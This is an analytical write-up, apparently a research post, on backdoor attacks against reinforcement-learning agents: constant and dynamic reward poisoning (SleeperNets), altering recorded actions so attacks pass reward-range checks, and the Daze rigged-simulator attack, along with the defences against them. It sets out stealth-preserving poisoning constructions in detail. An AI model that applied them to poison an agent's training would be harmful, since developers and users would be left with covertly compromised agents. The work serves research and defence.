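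In this model the trigger is equally likely in every state, so an action can change the number of later triggers only by changing how long the episode lasts. If the episode never ends, as with the farm robot, ΔN is 0 and some constant always achieves attack success. Suppose the rival wants the robot to stay where it is whenever it sees the trigger. Leaving the depot gains the robot at most 2 in later true reward, so at γ = 0.9 any c above 0.9 × 2/2 = 0.9 is enough. The bonuses also don't affect where the robot goes when the trigger is absent, since the expected number of bonuses is the same in the field as at the depot.

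This changes if the attacker chooses which states get the trigger. BadRL, one of the earlier attacks that Rathbun and colleagues test, inserts it mainly in states where the target action would do the most damage. An agent can then collect more bonuses by visiting those states more often, even in an environment that never ends.

### Low poisoning rates and the cost in stealth

Real attacks use poisoning rates far below 10% or 30%. Rathbun and colleagues, for example, use 0.5% or less in their main experiments. If the trigger appears with probability β at each step, ΔN can't exceed β/(1 − γ), the count for an episode that never ends. With β = 0.5% and γ = 0.99, γΔN is at most 0.99 × 0.005/0.01, or about 0.5. This is well below 2, so in any environment with bounded rewards, a large enough constant makes the target action the best choice in every triggered state. If true rewards lie between 0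 and 1, c = 66 is always enough.

This is a calculation from the model, not a published theorem. It concerns the best policy under the false rewards, which a neural network may not find. It also depends on γ, as M1 shows when each untriggered step in Survive pays 1:

| Discount factor γ | Smallest c if the trigger appears only at Start | Smallest c if it also appears on 0.5% of later steps |
|---|---|---|
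| 0.9 | 4.5 | 4.6 |
| 0.99 | 49.5 | 65.5 |
| 0.997 | 166 | 977 |
| 0.998 | 249.5 | none |

In the inception paper, Rathbun and colleagues say that static poisoning in their similar example needs an arbitrarily large c as γ approaches 1, which agrees with the middle column. In the last column, no constant, however large, works once γ reaches 2/(2 + β), which is about 0.9975 at this poisoning rate.

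At γ = 0.99 the attacker can still make the attack succeed by raising c, but may lose stealth. In M2 with a final reward of 1, the same poisoning rate and the same γ, the agent switches to the slow route once c exceeds about 2. In M1 the attack needs c above 65.5. If an environment begins by sending the agent at random to a copy of M1 or a copy of M2, every constant fails at this poisoning rate, because values up to 65.5 don't install the target action throughout and values above about 2 make the agent take the slow route in M2.

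The experiments in *SleeperNets* reflect the same conflict. For most environments, Rathbun and colleagues tested two constants, one near the smallest at which the earlier attacks had any success and one near the largest that mostly preserved the agent's ordinary performance.

Lowering the poisoning rate β can, in theory, resolve the conflict between success and stealth. In the combined environment, a rate of 0.01% reduces the constant needed for success to about 50 and raises the limit for stealth to about 101, so the attacker can achieve both with c = 60. The bonuses are large but too rare to make a longer route worthwhile. In practice, the agent must also see the trigger often enough to learn what to do, which isn't included in this calculation.

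### One environment for each attack, or one for all of them

Rathbun and colleagues write that constant poisoning is insufficient "irrespective of how large c or β are". In their appendix, they prove that for every constant c and poisoning rate β, there is an environment in which that attack fails. Because the environment may depend on c and β, this is weaker than the claim the quotation could suggest, that no constant attack ever works in M1 or M2.

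M1 and M2 use this freedom by setting their true rewards equal to c, so if the attacker doubles the constant, the environment's rewards double too. M2 also needs a discount factor above 1 − β, a threshold that moves closer to 1 as the attacker lowers the poisoning rate.

For a fixed poisoning rate β, a single version of M1 is a counterexample for every positive constant c. If γ is above 2/(2 + β) and Survive gives any fixed reward of 0 or more, no positive c installs the target action at Start.

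M2 doesn't support the corresponding claim. With a fixed final reward R, the fast route remains best as long as c is below (1 − γ)(1 − β)R/(γβ). Any positive c also makes the agent take a⁺ whenever it sees the trigger in M2, because the difference between +c and −c is more than the slow route could recover. A small enough constant therefore achieves both success and stealth.

No single environment with finitely many states and actions and γ below 1 resists every combination of c and β. The attacker can first choose c large enough to succeed at all sufficiently low values of β, then lower β until the triggered steps are too rare to change which actions are best on the untriggered ones. This argument again concerns optimal policies, and the required β might be so low that a real agent would hardly ever encounter the trigger during training.

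Even the weaker version of the theorem shows that an attacker can't choose one c and one β in advance and rely on them in every environment. The converse that Ng and colleagues proved for reward shaping has the same form.

### Fixed rewards that the proofs don't cover

The proofs also depend on the attacker using a bonus and a penalty of the same size. Some attacks use only a bonus. *TooBadRL* (2025) replaces the reward with a large positive value when the agent takes the target action under an attack, and leaves the true reward unchanged for any other action. *TooBadRL* suggests, for example, using the highest reward seen during an initial period of training. In M1 this would be the reward for one step in Survive. The agent then chooses between receiving that reward once and receiving it at every step forever, starting one step later. It prefers the second option when γ > 1/2. Without a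 penalty for other actions, the attack fails over a wider range of discount factors than ±c does.

The bonus causes the failures in both environments, and an attacker can avoid it by using only a penalty, giving a reward of 0 for the target action and −q for any other. The agent then cannot collect bonuses by prolonging the episode. The condition for success becomes q > γΔG, which a large enough penalty always satisfies when rewards are bounded. In M1, with γ = 0.9 and a reward of 1 per step in Survive, q = 9 is enough at any poisoning rate. In M2, the fast route remains the best one.

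Penalties alone can also damage stealth because the agent actually carries out the target action when the trigger appears during training. Suppose the shortest route to a goal runs along a cliff and the target action is to step over the edge. An agent that has learned to obey the trigger may take a longer route to avoid being near the cliff when the trigger appears, even though the shorter route is safe when the trigger is absent.

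A fixed table can remove this side effect as well. The attacker needs the triggered copy of each state to be worth exactly as much as the original, so that the agent has no reason to seek or avoid the trigger. Let V\*(s) be the best achievable value of state s in the true environment. The attacker sets the following rewards in the triggered copy of s:

Target action: V\*(s) − γ · E[V\*(s′)]

Any other action: V\*(s) − γ · E[V\*(s′)] − 1

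Here s′ is the state that the action leads to, and its value is the same with or without the trigger. When the trigger is present, the target action is worth V\*(s) and every other action is worth 1 less, so the agent takes the target action. When the trigger is absent, every action has its true value, so the agent's ordinary behaviour stays optimal. This construction applies the method of choosing action values first to an environment with two copies of each state.

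For M1 with γ = 0.9 and a reward of 1 per step in Survive, the table assigns rewards of 9 to a⁺ and −1 to a₁ at Start, and 1 to a⁺ and 0 to a₁ in Survive. At Start, a⁺ is worth 9 and a₁ is worth −1 + 0.9 × 10 = 8. Neither the poisoning rate nor the learner's progress matters, but the attacker has to know the optimal values and the transition probabilities to fill in the table.

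## Proofs for dynamic rewards: cancelling the future consequences of an action

An attacker who doesn't know the optimal values can instead calculate the false rewards from the agent's current policy and recalculate them as the agent learns. Rathbun and colleagues, who devised this method, prove that every optimal policy under these rewards takes the attacker's chosen action whenever the trigger appears and otherwise performs the original task optimally.

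### The poisoned environment

Let δ be the function that adds the trigger, so that δ(s) is the triggered copy of an ordinary state s. The trigger appears with probability β and leaves the effects of actions unchanged, as with constant poisoning. The reward R′ depends on whether the trigger was present before the step and whether it is present after:

| Step | Reward R′ |
|---|---|
| Ordinary s to ordinary s′ | R(s, a, s′) |
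| Ordinary s to triggered δ(s′) | R(s, a, s′) − γV(δ(s′)) + γV(s′) |
| Triggered δ(s) to any state x | 1[a = a⁺] − γV(x) |

Here R is the true reward, and 1[a = a⁺] is 1 if the agent takes the target action and 0 otherwise. V is the value of the agent's current policy in the poisoned environment.

When the agent acts in a triggered state, the term −γV(x) cancels the discounted return the agent can expect afterwards, so the actions differ only in the reward of 1 for the target action.

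On the step into a triggered state, the term −γV(δ(s′)) removes the value of the triggered copy and +γV(s′) replaces it with the value of the ordinary state, so the agent has no reason to seek or avoid the trigger. Each isolated trigger requires two false rewards, one on the step into the triggered state and one on the step out.

Without the reward corrections made when the agent enters a triggered state, the attack would damage the agent's ordinary behaviour. A triggered state has a value of at most 1, however good the underlying state, so each trigger would act like an early end to the episode with a final reward of 1. The agent would plan as if its discount factor were γ(1 − β), and would also receive a small bonus for each step the episode continued. With γ = 0.99 and β = 1%, the weight of a reward 100 steps away would fall from 37% to 13%.

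### The value of triggered and ordinary states

The first of Rathbun and colleagues' two lemmas is that a triggered state's value equals the probability that the policy takes a⁺ there. Suppose the agent takes action a in δ(s) and reaches x. Adding the reward to the discounted value of x gives

1[a = a⁺] − γV(x) + γV(x) = 1[a = a⁺]

This is the same for every x. Averaging over the policy's actions gives V(δ(s)) = π(a⁺ | δ(s)), the probability that the policy chooses a⁺ in that state.

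The second lemma is that every ordinary state has the same value as in the original environment, for every policy. Suppose the agent takes action a in s and the original environment would send it to s′. If no trigger appears, the step is worth R(s, a, s′) + γV(s′). If the trigger does appear, the step is worth

R(s, a, s′) − γV(δ(s′)) + γV(s′) + γV(δ(s′)) = R(s, a, s′) + γV(s′)

The two cases are equal, so β drops out. What remains is the equation that defines the policy's value in the original environment:

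V(s) = E[R(s, a, s′) + γV(s′)]

Like the Bellman optimality equation, it has only one solution when γ is below 1, so the two values must be equal. Rathbun and colleagues prove this with the eigenvalues of the transition matrix. For tasks with a fixed number of steps, they work backwards from the last step.

The lemmas remove the apparent circularity in the definition of R′, where the rewards depend on values that depend on the rewards. By these lemmas, the attacker can replace V(δ(s)) with the probability of a⁺ and V(s) with the policy's value in the original environment, neither of which depends on the false rewards.

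### Success and stealth

Both theorems now follow. The value of a triggered state is a probability, so it can't exceed 1, and it reaches 1 only if the agent always takes a⁺. A policy is therefore optimal in the triggered states exactly when it always takes a⁺ there. In the ordinary states, each policy has the same value as before the attack, so the same policies are optimal.

The lemmas also cover a learner that finds a nearly optimal policy, which the theorems do not. If a policy's value in an ordinary state of the poisoned environment is 0.1 below the best possible, it is also 0.1 below the best possible in the original environment. If its value in a triggered state is 0.1 below the best possible, the agent takes a⁺ there 90% of the time.

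M1, where constant rewards can fail, provides a check. Let γ = 0.9 and let each step in Survive give a true reward of 1, so that Survive is worth 10. The action a⁺ ends the episode and a₁ leads to Survive. If the trigger doesn't appear on the next step, the action values at Start are:

| At Start | Action | Reward received | Discounted value afterwards | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trigger present | a⁺ | 1 | 0 | 1 |
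| Trigger present | a₁ | −9 | 9 | 0 |
| Trigger absent | a⁺ | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Trigger absent | a₁ | 0 | 9 | 9 |

The agent obeys the trigger when it is present and chooses survival when it is absent. The totals stay the same if the trigger appears when the agent arrives in Survive. For an agent that has learned to obey, the triggered copy of Survive has a value of 1. An agent coming from an untriggered Start then receives 0 − 0.9 + 9 = 8.1 for the step and 0.9 afterwards, again a total of 9.

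The same calculation works for any discount factor below 1. At γ = 0.998 and a poisoning rate of 0.5%, where every constant reward fails, the dynamic rule succeeds by giving a reward of −499 for a₁.

### Learning while the rewards change

The theorems compare policies, each evaluated under its own false rewards. A learner instead receives the rewards that belong to its current policy at any moment and looks for actions that would do better under those same rewards.

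Mandal, Triantafyllou and Radanovic (2022), in *Performative Reinforcement Learning*, study environments that change in response to the agent's policy, and distinguish two kinds of solution. A performatively optimal policy earns the most once the environment has responded to it. A performatively stable policy is the best response to the environment it produces, so a learner that reaches it cannot earn more in that environment by changing policy.

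The two can differ even with only one state. In one of their examples, an agent chooses action a with probability θ and action b otherwise. The rewards are ½ − εθ for a and ½ + εθ for b, with ε small and positive. Always choosing b is stable and gives an average reward of ½ per step. Choosing a a quarter of the time raises the average to ½ + ε/8, but it isn't stable, because b then has a higher reward than a and the learner would drift back towards b.

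Under R′, the two kinds of solution are the same. Rathbun and colleagues don't discuss this, but it follows from the algebra in their lemmas. Suppose the agent considers changing one action and then returning to its current policy π, with the false rewards held fixed. In a triggered state, a⁺ is worth 1 and every other action is worth 0. In an ordinary state, each action has the same value as it does under π in the original environment. If no such change can improve a policy, that policy must therefore obey the trigger and be optimal for the original task.

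The simplest case of learning is policy iteration, which calculates the action values of the current policy, switches to the best action in every state, and repeats. Under R′, it makes the same changes in ordinary states as it would without an attack, and it switches to a⁺ in every triggered state in the first round.

Mandal (2026), in *Local and Global Stability in Performative Reinforcement Learning*, notes that other environments that respond to the agent may have no deterministic stable policy if the response can be abrupt. Mandal gives an algorithm that instead uses a mixture of policies to approach stability, to within a gap that grows with how much the transition probabilities depend on the policy. That gap would be zero under R′, because only the rewards depend on the policy.

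### What the proofs assume

Rathbun and colleagues assume that triggered states never occur naturally, because otherwise the same state would need both a true reward and a false one. They say attacks can still work if these states occur naturally but rarely. In their simulated robot-driving task, the trigger makes the agent's sensors show four objects of a certain kind around it, while the real environment contains only one.

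The proof also assumes that δ is invertible, meaning that no two ordinary states look the same once the trigger is added. The second lemma uses this to match each triggered state with one ordinary state. A patch on a screen could break the assumption by covering the only pixels that differ between two states. But in practice the attacker sees the original state before adding the trigger, so an attacker who records it can calculate every term of R′ without inverting δ. The assumption therefore seems to matter more for the notation than for the attack.

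The assumption that the learner finds an optimal policy is much stronger. Rathbun and colleagues reason that a training algorithm is designed to maximize return and must therefore produce a policy that meets both of the attacker's aims, but training a neural network doesn't guarantee an optimal policy. With γ = 0.99 and true rewards between 0 and 1, ordinary states can be worth up to 100, while obeying the trigger is worth only 1 more than disobeying it. A network whose estimates are off by a few units could therefore value disobeying more highly.

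Their working attack has two settings that relax the theory. It gives c or −c in place of 1 or 0, and it multiplies the subtracted future value by a number α between 0 and 1. The reward in a triggered state becomes

±c − αγV(x)

With α = 1, the attack cancels all future consequences of the action. With α = 0, it gives the same reward in triggered states as constant poisoning. If triggers are too rare to appear twice in a row, the target action is optimal in M1 when 2c exceeds (1 − α) × 9. The attacker therefore needs c above 4.5 with no cancellation (α = 0), above 2.25 with half (α = 0.5), and above 0 with full cancellation (α = 1). A larger c also widens the margin that the network has to detect.

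Finally, the attacker must know the value of the agent's current policy in each state the agent reaches. How the attacker could learn these values depends on when they act.

### Attacking after the episode or during it

In earlier backdoor attacks, including the one by Kiourti and colleagues, the attacker sees each state, decides whether to add the trigger, watches the agent's action and sets the reward before the next step. Rathbun and colleagues call this an inner-loop attack. Their own attack, SleeperNets, is an outer-loop attack, in which the attacker waits until the episode is over and then edits the record before the agent learns from it.

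The finished record gives the attacker an estimate of V. If the agent was in state x at some step, the attacker adds up the rewards from that step to the end, discounted back to x:

V̂(x) = r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …

where r₀ is the reward for the first step after x. One episode may be lucky or unlucky, but the average of V̂ over many episodes is the value of the policy that produced them. The agent hasn't seen any triggers during these episodes, so strictly V̂ estimates the policy's value in the original environment. By the second lemma, that is also its value in the poisoned one.

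For a learner that uses complete returns, random variation in later rewards also cancels. If the attacker poisons one step and subtracts γV̂ from its reward, the later rewards in that episode add exactly the same amount back to the return. The return recorded for the triggered state is then exactly 1 or 0 when c and α are set as the theory requires.

In Q-learning, the agent adds back its own estimate of the best action's value, while V̂ reflects what the agent actually earned, including losses from random exploration, so the two don't cancel exactly while the agent is still exploring. Deep Q-learning also keeps old experience in a buffer and trains on it repeatedly, so the agent learns from a mix of false rewards that the attacker calculated for several past policies.

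A step-by-step attacker must choose each reward before the later rewards exist, so it can't calculate V̂. It would have to get the values another way, such as from a separate network that predicts them. BadRL trains such a network in advance to decide where to put the trigger, but the attacker needs full access to the victim's environment to train it. Rathbun and colleagues show that waiting for the end of the episode makes dynamic rewards practical, but they don't prove that a step-by-step attacker could never produce them.

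Because the attacker waits to insert the trigger until after the agent has acted, the agent gets an example of a⁺ in a triggered state only if it happened to take a⁺ at a step the attacker later edits. An agent that rarely takes the target action provides few such examples. Waiting also helps the attacker, because the trigger never causes the agent to take a harmful target action during training, so the agent can't learn to avoid places where the trigger would be dangerous.

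The printed algorithm also differs from the definition of R′ in how it corrects the reward on the step before the trigger. It subtracts γ times the new reward in the triggered state, while the definition subtracts γ times that state's value, which also includes later rewards. Suppose the agent moves from an untriggered Start in M1 to Survive, where the attacker adds the trigger and finds that the recorded action was a⁺. With α = 1 and c = 1, the definition gives the correct total return of 9 from Start, but the printed rule gives 17.1. At low poisoning rates the error affects few steps, but the stealth theorem doesn't strictly cover the algorithm as printed.

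Rathbun and colleagues have also changed their description of the access an attacker needs. In the first version of *SleeperNets*, they wrote that both kinds of attack require breaking into the machine on which the agent trains. In the conference version, they say that the step-by-step attacker needs access to both the environment and the training system, while the attacker who waits needs control over the training process. They acknowledge that this seems a strong assumption, but argue that server breaches are common, citing 5,175 in a 2024 count by Verizon. In *Beware Untrusted Simulators*, they describe editing finished episodes as the more invasive approach, often requiring malware that can read and change the training machine's memory. An attacker targeting an agent trained on a stored data set would only need to alter the file.

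### Freezing the false rewards

Unlike a constant, R′ varies from state to state and changes as the agent learns. *A Unified Framework for Dynamic Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning* similarly distinguishes revising a reward rule over time from making the rule depend on the state. Rathbun and colleagues' theorems don't separate the two effects, because R′ has both.

To separate them, suppose the attacker calculates R′ once, for a policy that is optimal in the original environment and always obeys the trigger, and never changes it again. Let V\* be the optimal value in the original environment. By the lemmas, an ordinary state is worth V\*(s) under this policy and a triggered state is worth 1. The false rewards become a fixed table:

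| Step | Frozen reward |
|---|---|
| Ordinary s to ordinary s′ | R(s, a, s′) |
| Ordinary s to triggered δ(s′) | R(s, a, s′) + γ(V\*(s′) − 1) |
| Triggered δ(s) to ordinary s′ | 1[a = a⁺] − γV\*(s′) |
| Triggered δ(s) to triggered δ(s′) | 1[a = a⁺] − γ |

No entry in this table depends on what the learner is doing. To find the best policy under it, we guess that the optimal value is V\*(s) in each ordinary state and 1 in each triggered state, then check the guess in the Bellman equation. In a triggered state, the future cancels as before, so a⁺ is worth 1, every other action is worth 0, and the maximum is 1, as required. In an ordinary state, each action is worth E[R(s, a, s′) + γV\*(s′)], whether or not there is a trigger on the next step. This is the action's true optimal value, so the maximum over actions is V\*(s).

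The guess therefore solves the Bellman equation, and it is the only solution. The optimal policies under the frozen table always take a⁺ when the trigger is present and are optimal for the original task otherwise. Rathbun and colleagues identify the same policies in their theorems for the dynamic rule. They don't make this argument, but it uses only their equations.

So the backdoor works because the corruption varies across states, which lets the attacker subtract a different amount for each place an action might lead. It doesn't depend on adapting to the learner. Rathbun and colleagues' explanation of their counterexamples is consistent with this, because the two limits they identify don't apply to a fixed table. They say a constant fails in M1 because it can't scale with the discount factor, and in M2 because it can't vary across states.

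A reward that changes over time does not necessarily alter what an agent learns. *Automating Potential-based Reward Shaping with Vision Language Model Guidance* (2026) relies on an earlier result that potential-based shaping preserves the optimal policies even when the potentials change throughout training.

The frozen table and the earlier fixed table, which makes each triggered copy worth as much as its original, differ only by potential-based shaping. The potential is 0 for ordinary states and V\*(s) − 1 for triggered ones. In M1, the triggered Start has a potential of 8, so the earlier table's rewards of 9 for a⁺ and −1 for a₁ become 1 and −9 in the frozen table. Both tables therefore install the same behaviour, but the earlier one leaves the reward unchanged on the step before the trigger.

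### What following the learner adds

To build the frozen table, the attacker must solve the victim's task before the agent does. Using the wrong values can make the attack fail. Suppose the trigger is at the farm robot's depot, the target action is "stay", and triggers are rare enough for later ones not to matter. The attacker could calculate the table from the optimal values, 18 for the depot and 20 for the field. Or the attacker could use the values of an early policy that always returns to the depot and stays there, which are 10 and 9. If the robot later learns to act optimally whenever the trigger is absent, the triggered actions have these values:

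| Values used for the table | Reward for staying | Reward for leaving | Total value of staying | Total value of leaving |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Optimal policy | −15.2 | −18 | 1 | 0 |
| Early policy | −8 | −8.1 | 8.2 | 9.9 |

The table based on the early policy subtracts too little for the field, because the robot wasn't yet making good use of it. Once the robot learns to stay in the field, leaving the depot becomes the better choice even when the trigger is present. A dynamic attacker would recalculate the rewards as the robot improved and end up with the first row of the table.

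Even the correct frozen table can also mislead the agent for a while. Suppose instead that the target action at the depot is "move". The frozen rewards are then −17 for moving and −16.2 for staying. If the robot's current policy is still to return to the depot and stay there, moving is worth −17 + 0.9 × 9 = −8.9 and staying is worth −16.2 + 0.9 × 10 = −7.2. The robot therefore stays when the trigger appears, until it learns how valuable the field is. Under the dynamic rule, moving is worth 1 and staying is worth 0 from the start.

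An attacker who adjusts the rewards to follow the learner therefore doesn't need to know the optimal values in advance, and keeps the target action ahead at every stage of training. If the attacker already knows the optimal values, a fixed reward table leads to the same final behaviour.

### The size of the false rewards

Rathbun and colleagues name the size of the reward changes as the main limitation of SleeperNets. Across all possible environments, there is no upper limit to how far R′ can move a reward. When α is large, a victim who scans the rewards for outliers may detect the attack.

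The size of the false reward depends on the future value it cancels. If true rewards lie between 0 and 1, a state can be worth up to 1/(1 − γ), so the false reward in a triggered state can be as low as −γ/(1 − γ). This is −9 at γ = 0.9, −99 at γ = 0.99 and −999 at γ = 0.999. In the inception paper, Rathbun and colleagues point out that the dynamic rule produces these values automatically, and show that the rule can fail if the victim clips them.

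Freezing the table doesn't make the changes smaller, because the frozen rewards contain the same future values. Part of their size is unavoidable. In M1 with γ = 0.9, ending the episode gives up a future worth 9. If the attacker leaves Survive worth 10, any false rewards that install a⁺ at Start must differ by more than 9 between the two actions. R′ makes them differ by 10.

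## Counterexamples under a natural reward range: where dynamic rewards also fail

The dynamic rule can require false rewards far outside the true range, such as the −9 in M1, so it loses its guarantee if the victim's training program limits the size of rewards.

Rathbun and colleagues consider both clipping and rescaling rewards in the inception paper. Rescaling alone wouldn't stop an attack, because dividing every reward by the same number leaves the best policy unchanged. Clipping replaces any reward above an upper bound, or below a lower one, with that bound. This hinders an attack more because it shrinks the outsized false rewards and leaves the true ones as they were.

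The victim can also flag any reward outside the range that the task can give. This check never flags a true reward and has no effect on learning. In the Atari game Q\*bert, where true rewards lie between 0 and 1, the unrestricted constant and dynamic attacks produced rewards as high as 6 and as low as −5.

### An environment with one decision

Rathbun and colleagues' counterexample is M1 with new names and a reward of 1 per step for surviving. At Start, a⁺ still ends the episode, and the other action, a, leads to Prosper, the rewarding state.

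Suppose the trigger appears at Start and γ = 0.9. The dynamic rule gives 1 for a⁺ and −9 for a, which clipping turns into 1 and 0. A constant attack with c of 1 or more also ends up with 1 and 0. No other rewards in the allowed range favour a⁺ more strongly, yet the action values are

Q(a⁺) = 1

Q(a) = γ/(1 − γ)

The two are equal at γ = 1/2, and a is better at every higher γ. Constant and dynamic poisoning therefore both fail, and so does any fixed reward table that stays in range.

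Clipping can even make the dynamic rule worse than a constant attack. When the trigger appears in Prosper, the dynamic rule gives 1 − 0.9 × 10 = −8 for a⁺ and −9 for any other action. Clipping raises both to 0, so the agent has no reason to choose a⁺ there either. A constant attack still gives 1 for a⁺ and 0 for other actions in Prosper, and it succeeds in that state.

The attacker could try to make Prosper less attractive by giving a reward of 0 whenever the trigger appears there. But a backdoor attacker can't change the reward between two untriggered states, so a later step keeps its true reward with probability (1 − β)². The value of a then can't fall below (1 − β)²γ/(1 − γ). To bring it under 1, the attacker has to insert the trigger very often:

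| Discount factor γ | Value of a⁺ | Value of a with Prosper's rewards intact | Poisoning rate needed to make a⁺ better |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | 1 | 1.5 | over 18% |
| 0.9 | 1 | 9 | over 67% |
| 0.99 | 1 | 99 | over 90% |
| 0.999 | 1 | 999 | over 97% |

At realistic poisoning rates, the trigger has almost no effect on what Prosper is worth.

### How much one false reward can change

Let W be the difference between the highest and lowest allowed rewards. On a single triggered step, the attacker can at best give the target action the highest reward and every other action the lowest, which favours the target action by W. The values of the states that follow can differ by as much as W/(1 − γ), or 100W at γ = 0.99. If triggers are rare, the attack fails wherever the target action reduces the agent's discounted future reward by more than W.

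Many actions reduce the return by less than that. The farm robot's rewards run from 0 to 2, so W is 2. Suppose the trigger appears at the depot and the target action is "stay", which only delays the robot's trip to the field by one step. With γ = 0.9, staying is worth 2 + 0.9 × 18 = 18.2 and leaving is worth 0 + 0.9 × 20 = 18, so the attack succeeds.

The same is true wherever the agent can undo the target action in one step, by moving directly from where the target action leads to where the other action would have taken it. Taking the target action then reduces later value by at most W, or γW after discounting, which is less than the attacker's advantage of W. This calculation isn't in the inception paper, but it suggests that a reward range mainly protects against backdoors whose target action does lasting damage, the extreme case being an action that ends the episode.

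### Attackers who can change more rewards

The counterexample also requires the attacker to leave most of Prosper's rewards unchanged. An attacker who can overwrite every reward can install the same backdoor at Start while keeping rewards between 0 and 1. They give 1 for a⁺ when the trigger is present at Start, 1 for a when it is absent, and 0 for everything else, including every step in Prosper. Each wanted action is worth 1 and each unwanted action 0, whatever the discount factor. A fixed reward table is therefore enough, but anyone who compared the rewards in Prosper with the true ones would notice the attack.

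Rangi and colleagues' impossibility result comes from a different restriction on which rewards the attacker may change. In their example, there are two states, and an agent acts for two steps. At each step, it can stay in its current state or move to the other. Moving gives a reward of 1, while staying gives 0.25 in state 1 and 0.6 in state 2. The attacker wants the agent to always stay, but may change only the reward for moving.

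An agent that starts in state 1 and stays twice earns 0.5. If it moves first and then stays, it earns at least 0.6, because the attacker can cut the moving reward to 0 but can't change the 0.6 reward for then staying. The attack therefore fails by 0.1. If the attacker could also change the reward for staying, raising it in state 1 from 0.25 to just over 0.3, well within the range, would be enough.

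Rangi and colleagues restore the guarantee by letting the attacker change actions as well as rewards. Whenever the learner chooses an unwanted action, the attacker substitutes the target action and reports a reward of 0. The learner sees the same next state whichever action it picks, but only the target action brings a positive reward. Changing actions without changing rewards isn't enough, because the target and unwanted actions then look equally good.

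The theorem assumes that the average true reward for every target action is above 0 and that the learner's regret grows roughly as √T over T episodes. The attacker doesn't need to know the environment. The number of substituted actions and the total change to rewards also grow roughly as √T, so their averages per episode become negligible as T grows.

### Forcing the target action during training

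In one version of Kiourti and colleagues' backdoor attack, the attacker also forces the agent to take the target action on some triggered steps. Rathbun and colleagues model this as forcing a⁺ with probability ρ and letting the agent follow its own policy otherwise.

In the one-decision environment, forcing an action doesn't change either action's value, because an action's value doesn't depend on how the agent came to take it. If the attacker forces a⁺ at Start, the episode still ends and the agent still receives at most 1. Forcing gives the agent more examples of a⁺, which can help if it would otherwise rarely try the action, but here the agent only learns more reliably that a⁺ is worse.

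Rangi and colleagues' attack avoids this problem because the learner doesn't know the attacker has replaced its action, so it credits the result to the action it chose. When an attacker forces a⁺ as Kiourti and colleagues describe, the learner correctly links a⁺ with its effects.

### Changing the record of which action the agent took

The attack in the inception paper breaks that link. After an episode, the attacker finds a step where the agent's action turned out well, adds the trigger to the recorded state, replaces the recorded action with a⁺, and leaves the rest of the episode unchanged. In the one-decision environment, a record of "Start, a, Prosper" becomes "Start with trigger, a⁺, Prosper". The agent then learns that a⁺ leads to Prosper when the trigger is present, although a⁺ would end the episode.

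In the theoretical version, choosing a⁺ in a triggered state has the same consequences as the best ordinary action there. The attacker also adjusts the reward while keeping it between the lowest and highest true rewards, L and U:

Target action: min( r + (r̂ − L)/γ, U )

Any other action: max( r − (U − r̂)/γ, L )

Here r and r̂ are the true rewards for the current step and the preceding step. As under the dynamic rule, the attacker cancels each bonus or penalty by adjusting the preceding step's reward. Cancelling a bonus of at most (r̂ − L)/γ means subtracting at most r̂ − L from that reward, so it stays in range too.

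Rathbun and colleagues prove that, in this environment, a⁺ is the best action in every triggered state, whatever policy the agent is following. They also prove that a policy is optimal in the ordinary states of the poisoned environment exactly when it is optimal for the original task. Like the dynamic rule, they assume that triggered states never occur naturally and match ordinary states one to one. They also assume that the attacker knows which action is best. In practice, the attack trains a neural network to estimate the best action.

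The proof that the attack succeeds shows only that a⁺ is at least as good as any other action. In the paper's worked example, a⁺ receives a bonus of 1, so at γ = 0.9 it is worth 10 and a is worth 9. But the formula gives the full bonus only if the previous reward was at least γ. If the previous reward was 0, both actions at Start are worth 9 and the agent has no reason to prefer a⁺. The same tie occurs whenever the previous reward and the best action's reward are both the lowest possible, which would be common in a game where most steps score nothing.

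The working attack avoids these ties by always giving U for the target action and L for any other. However, if the previous reward is at L, the attacker can't lower it to cancel the bonus. The agent then gains by reaching a triggered state, as it did in M2, and the stealth theorem no longer strictly applies. Rathbun and colleagues report that this version had better attack success than the exact formula, with similar performance on the ordinary task.

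The stealth theorem is also slightly too strong. A policy can be optimal for the original task and still take a disastrous action other than a⁺ when it sees the trigger. In the poisoned environment, this action lowers the value of the ordinary states leading up to the trigger, so the policy isn't optimal there. The attacker needs only the converse, that an agent trained to be optimal in the poisoned environment also performs the original task optimally.

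### Changing the simulator and leaving rewards alone

*Beware Untrusted Simulators*, by Rathbun and colleagues, describes an attack called Daze. The attacker publishes a simulator but can't see or change the rewards, which the victim calculates separately.

When the agent takes a⁺ in a triggered state, the simulator ignores the action, removes the trigger and lets the agent choose again. If the agent takes any other action, the simulator puts it in a "dazed" state, where random actions replace the agent's choices for a while. The victim's reward function then scores whatever happened. The agent loses reward by not taking a⁺ because random actions usually score poorly.

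At a triggered Start with γ = 0.9, an agent that obeys gets to choose again and picks action a, for a return of 9. An agent that disobeys gets a random action, which ends the episode half the time, so its expected return is 4.5. At γ = 0.99, the returns are 99 and 49.5. The penalty for disobeying under Daze grows with the future reward the agent could lose, whereas with in-range false rewards the attacker's advantage stays at 1 however much future reward is at stake.

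Rathbun and colleagues' main assumption is that random action is never part of an optimal policy in any state. They also assume that the agent can tell ordinary, triggered and dazed states apart. Under these assumptions, they prove that every optimal policy in the rigged simulator always obeys the trigger and is also optimal for the original task.

The paper's formal version of the main assumption is stricter than this description. It requires that, for any policy that does no better than random action in some state, another policy does strictly better in every state. The farm robot's environment doesn't meet this requirement, because a robot that acts randomly at the depot but always stays in the field already does as well as possible in the field. The proof seems to need only the weaker assumption, which the farm robot's environment satisfies.

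Prosper violates even the weaker assumption, since every action there has the same result. The attack still works at Start, but when the trigger appears in Prosper, the agent loses nothing by ignoring it. Rathbun and colleagues argue that the results should still hold despite such exceptions if the agent might later reach a state where acting randomly is harmful, but an agent in Prosper can never reach such a state.

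The theorems also cover only optimal policies. Early in training, an agent might always end the episode at an untriggered Start. Obeying the trigger then gives it a return of 0, while disobeying leads to a random action with an expected return of 4.5. The agent has an incentive to obey only once its own choices are better than random.

### What a defence that watches rewards can miss

A range check would catch the unrestricted dynamic attack in the one-decision environment, but the inception attack is designed to pass it. Rathbun and colleagues warn that the failure of earlier attacks under a reward limit may give developers a false sense of security.

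A stricter check would recalculate each reward from what happened on that step and compare it with the stored value. This could expose false rewards inside the range, including those in the inception attack. A separate log of the actions the environment received could also reveal the altered records. Neither check would detect Daze, because its rewards are genuine and the simulator receives the actions the agent chose. Rathbun and colleagues recommend open-source or in-house simulators, whose code the victim can inspect, although they acknowledge that inspection can miss things. An attacker could disguise the random actions as domain randomisation, the common practice of adding noise to a simulator so that a robot copes better with the real world.

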